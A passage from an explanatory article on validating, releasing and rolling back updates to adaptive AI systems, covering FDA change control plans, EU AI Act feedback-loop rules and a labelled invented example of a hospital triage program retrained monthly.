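Moghaddam and Alipour illustrate this with a factory aisle that workers share with robots. If a technician often cuts corners, the robots start keeping a wider distance from that person within the same shift. The distance never falls below a fixed minimum. Over many shifts, the software also learns from people who wave a robot aside. A new version first runs alongside the current one without controlling anything, and it must pass a test before it takes over. Staff can withdraw it later.

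The distance follows a written rule that an auditor can read and that keeps the robots from switching back and forth. For example, a robot might widen the distance when its uncertainty about the technician's path rises above 10 per cent, and narrow it only when the uncertainty falls below 5 per cent. With a single limit of 10 per cent, tiny fluctuations around that limit would make the robot switch constantly.

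In the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, researchers rarely specified how they would validate, activate or withdraw an update in real use.

The gain model shows why limits on the fast part help. A pair can drift along the curve of equally good answers until its learning rates are too high, as happens at h = 2 and m = 0.5 when both rates are 0.5. If the designer keeps m between 0.8 and 1.25, a pair that moves the right distance must also have h between 0.8 and 1.25. The factor on the error then stays between −0.1 and 0, so the pair corrects errors almost at once. However, if a loose electrode halves the signal, the machine would need a gain of 2 to compensate fully, which is above the limit, so the user has to make up the difference until the next recalibration.

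A setting belongs in the fast part if a bad change shows up quickly and is easy to undo, as with the robot's distance. A hospital program's rule for recognising sick patients does not belong there, because its mistakes may take weeks to notice.

### One update from log to rollback

US medical device regulation offers a detailed public template for the slow part. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with a new device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes listed in it without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for an AI device include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The details here come from the 2024 edition,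 and the current 2025 edition keeps the same three parts.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) within a set margin of the original device's.

The update starts with a log, which needs to record the software's inputs, alarms and version number, as well as what the nurses did. Suppose the software gives 100 correct alarms and the nurses' treatment keeps 60 of those patients stable. If the log records only whether patients got worse, those 60 alarms will look false, and retraining will teach the software not to raise alarms for similar patients.

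The manufacturer then has to decide when to retrain. The FDA mentions three possible triggers: enough new data, a visible drift in the data, or a scheduled date. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives two examples of possible causes of drift, a new X-ray machine that changes how images look and a feedback loop. Retraining is a sensible response to the new machine, but with a feedback loop it may train the model on its own mistakes.

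The FDA recommends testing the new version on data that its developers cannot use while they build it. It also asks whether mistakes in the reference answers are independent of the device's mistakes. Suppose a program gets 90 per cent of yes-or-no cases right and 5 per cent of the reference answers are wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the program will appear 86 per cent accurate. If the experts who wrote the reference answers made all their mistakes by following the program, it will appear 95 per cent accurate.

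The FDA recommends comparing the new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a manufacturer compares each version only with the previous one and accepts a loss of up to 1 percentage point in sensitivity. Twelve monthly updates that each lose 0.9 points would all pass, and the device would end the year 10.8 points below where it started. With the same margin, the second update would fail a comparison with the original. The plan should require the manufacturer to record any test failure it can't resolve and not release that version.

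An update can pass these comparisons and still make mistakes where users trusted the old version. The compatibility score is meant to measure these mistakes. Even an improvement may not suit users' habits. Nurses who are used to false alarms may wait for a second sign before acting, which only wastes time with the better software. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to consider whether stored data are enough to test an update or people need to use the device.

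Releasing the new version to one ward first limits the harm it can do, but a small release can easily miss rare failures. Suppose the old version led to one serious error per 1,000 patients and the new one leads to two. A ward using the new version for 300 patients would have a 55 per cent chance of having no serious errors. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the wider release.

The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer will have criteria for going back to a previous version. These criteria are easier to agree on before the release, when nobody has a result to defend. Going back to the old software doesn't bring back users' old habits. If the newer version had fewer false alarms and nurses learned to respond to every alarm immediately, they will have to get used to false alarms again.

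*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under an authorised plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on test data from patients who were not in the training data. The developers also had to check that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. These checks cover the software's accuracy, but not how well doctors who know the old version work with the new one.

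### What the safeguards cost

The evidence for individual safeguards is mostly indirect, because the experiments usually had another purpose.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on how fast the machine changes | Overcorrection; adapting to a strategy the person is about to drop | Slower response to real changes | In Madduri's cursor experiment, error fell more with the slow decoder than with the fast one |
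| Scheduled updates | Two learners correcting the same error; users never getting to know one version | Known errors remain until the next update | Skill survived occasional decoder updates in studies with implanted electrodes |
| Frozen reference version | A slow decline that comparisons with the latest version miss | Someone has to maintain and run old software | Yeung's team used an original decoder to measure users' learning, but not as a safeguard |
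| Independent test data | Mistakes that the person and the machine share | Experts' time; the data go out of date | In the face experiment, a classifier trained on true answers had a bias of 1 point, against 15 for one trained on people's answers |
| Practice without the machine | Loss of skill or vigilance | Some cases go without the machine's help | Discouraging: Polish doctors still did some colonoscopies without the software, and their detection rate in these fell |

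A limit on how fast a setting can change works better when combined with a limit on how far it can move from a fixed reference version. A setting that may move by 1 per cent of its range per week can still move by half its range in a year. The second limit prevents this, but it will also block a large change that turns out to be necessary.

Scheduled updates give the benefit of turn-taking because the person has time to adapt before the machine changes again. Updating less often also lowers the risk of releasing a useless update by chance. If a test wrongly approves 5 per cent of useless updates, a team that tests twelve useless updates a year has a 46 per cent chance of releasing at least one. With four a year, the chance is 19 per cent. Rollbacks should not wait for the schedule, however, because the old version has already been tested and each day of delay prolongs the harm.

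In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors working without the software did ordinary examinations, which don't show them what they have missed, so the study doesn't show that practice is useless. Practice might work better if doctors decided first and then saw an accurate answer, as people did in the dot experiment. A clinic could hide the program's answer in a random 5 per cent of cases until the doctor has decided. This would take a little extra time and also show how well doctors do on their own. But their first judgements may already contain a bias learned from the program, so the clinic would still need to check them against what was really wrong with the patients.

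### The rules in the United States and Europe

The FDA's recommendations on change plans are not binding, but manufacturers have to follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. Departing from it would generally make the device illegal to sell. The plan covers only the changes it lists. If the retrained alarm software turned out to predict instability before it began, the manufacturer would need a new application to advertise this.

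The FDA is willing to consider plans in which the software updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic changes. In *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (2024), the FDA official Jessica Paulsen says the agency would probably also consider how manufacturers will monitor performance over time and across sites, and how they will inform users about automatic changes.

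According to Healthcare Dive, Paulsen told an advisory committee in November 2024 that the FDA had not authorised any adaptive AI device. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4 per cent) had such a plan. These 43 devices are not necessarily adaptive, because a plan may cover only updates that staff make by hand.

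*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 74 per cent of the plans described how the manufacturer would notify users. Of these, 70 per cent relied on changes to the label or instructions, and only 33 per cent on messages in the device's interface (some used both). A nurse who uses a program every day may never reread its instructions, so the interface is probably the better place to warn about a change that affects habits.

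Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says developers must remove the risk that a system's biased outputs affect the data it works with later, or reduce it as far as they can, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The Act's explanatory *Recital 155*, also on the Commission's site, describes monitoring after release as key to dealing with the risks of continued learning in good time.

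Article 15(4) would clearly apply to a high-risk hospital program that keeps learning from reports it has influenced. Whether it applies is less clear when a company retrains the program every month but each version stays fixed while doctors use it. The feedback loop through the training data is the same, so a cautious developer would assume that Article 15(4) applies. The provision sets no limit on bias and prescribes no test. It also doesn't cover doctors who lose skills while using a program that never learns.

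These duties don't apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, which include medical devices.

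### A triage program with monthly updates

Suppose two hospitals install the same program, which suggests whether an emergency patient is urgent. Nurses make the final decision, and each hospital retrains its program every month on those decisions. For 800 randomly chosen patients a month, the nurse records a judgement before seeing the program's suggestion. Weeks later, doctors who see neither the suggestion nor the nurse's judgement decide from the full medical record whether the patient was urgent. The first version of the program also keeps running in the background on the same patients.

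All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Invented results (per cent of patients) | Both hospitals at the start | Hospital A after six months | Hospital B after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's final decision agrees with the program | 86 | 90 | 90 |
| First version of the program is right | 90 | 82 | 90 |
| Current version is right | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Nurse is right before seeing the suggestion | 85 | 85 | 79 |
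| Nurse's final decision is right | 93 | 93 | 86 |
| Program and final decision are both wrong | 1.5 | 4 | 9.5 |

Agreement has risen equally in both hospitals, so it can't show that they need opposite treatment.

In hospital A, the first version has become much less accurate, which suggests that the patients have changed. Perhaps a nearby clinic closed and more elderly people now come to the hospital. The monthly updates have recovered seven of the eight points lost, and the nurses work as well on their own as before, which justifies further updates.

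Whether hospital A should update more often depends on how quickly each version goes out of date. Suppose accuracy is 91 per cent after an update and falls steadily to 87 per cent by the next one a month later. Updating every two weeks would raise the average from 89 to 90 per cent. But each test would have 400 patients instead of 800, and the margin of error on a version's accuracy would grow from about 2 percentage points to 3. If most of the decline comes from a change in the share of urgent patients, the hospital could instead keep the full updates monthly and let the program adjust its threshold for "urgent" every week within narrow limits.

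Even hospital A should reject some updates. Suppose the next version corrects 20 of the current version's mistakes among the 800 patients but makes 12 new ones. The net gain of eight could easily be due to chance. If nine of the new mistakes concern patients with chest pain, for whom the nurses usually accept the program's suggestion, the hospital should hold the update back.

In hospital B, the first version is as accurate as it ever was, so there was no change for the updates to adapt to. The updates have made the program five points worse, or about one point a month, which a comparison with the previous version could easily miss. The nurses have also become less accurate, and they and the program now make many of the same mistakes. Hospital B should restore the first version and stop retraining on the nurses' decisions. It could then retrain on the doctors' independent judgements, as long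 as it sets some of them aside for testing.

The freeze alone won't bring the nurses back to 85 per cent. They need practice in which they decide first and later learn whether the patient was urgent. The monthly sample would show whether the practice is working.

If both the first and the current version had fallen to 82 per cent, retraining would not be keeping up with the change in patients, and freezing the program or updating it more often would probably not help. The hospital would have to find out what the program is missing, such as a new illness or a measurement that it doesn't receive.

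The doctors' reviews alone would take about 67 hours a month at five minutes per record. The hospital would also have to count missed emergencies separately from false alarms, because an updated version can be more accurate overall but miss more patients who need immediate help.
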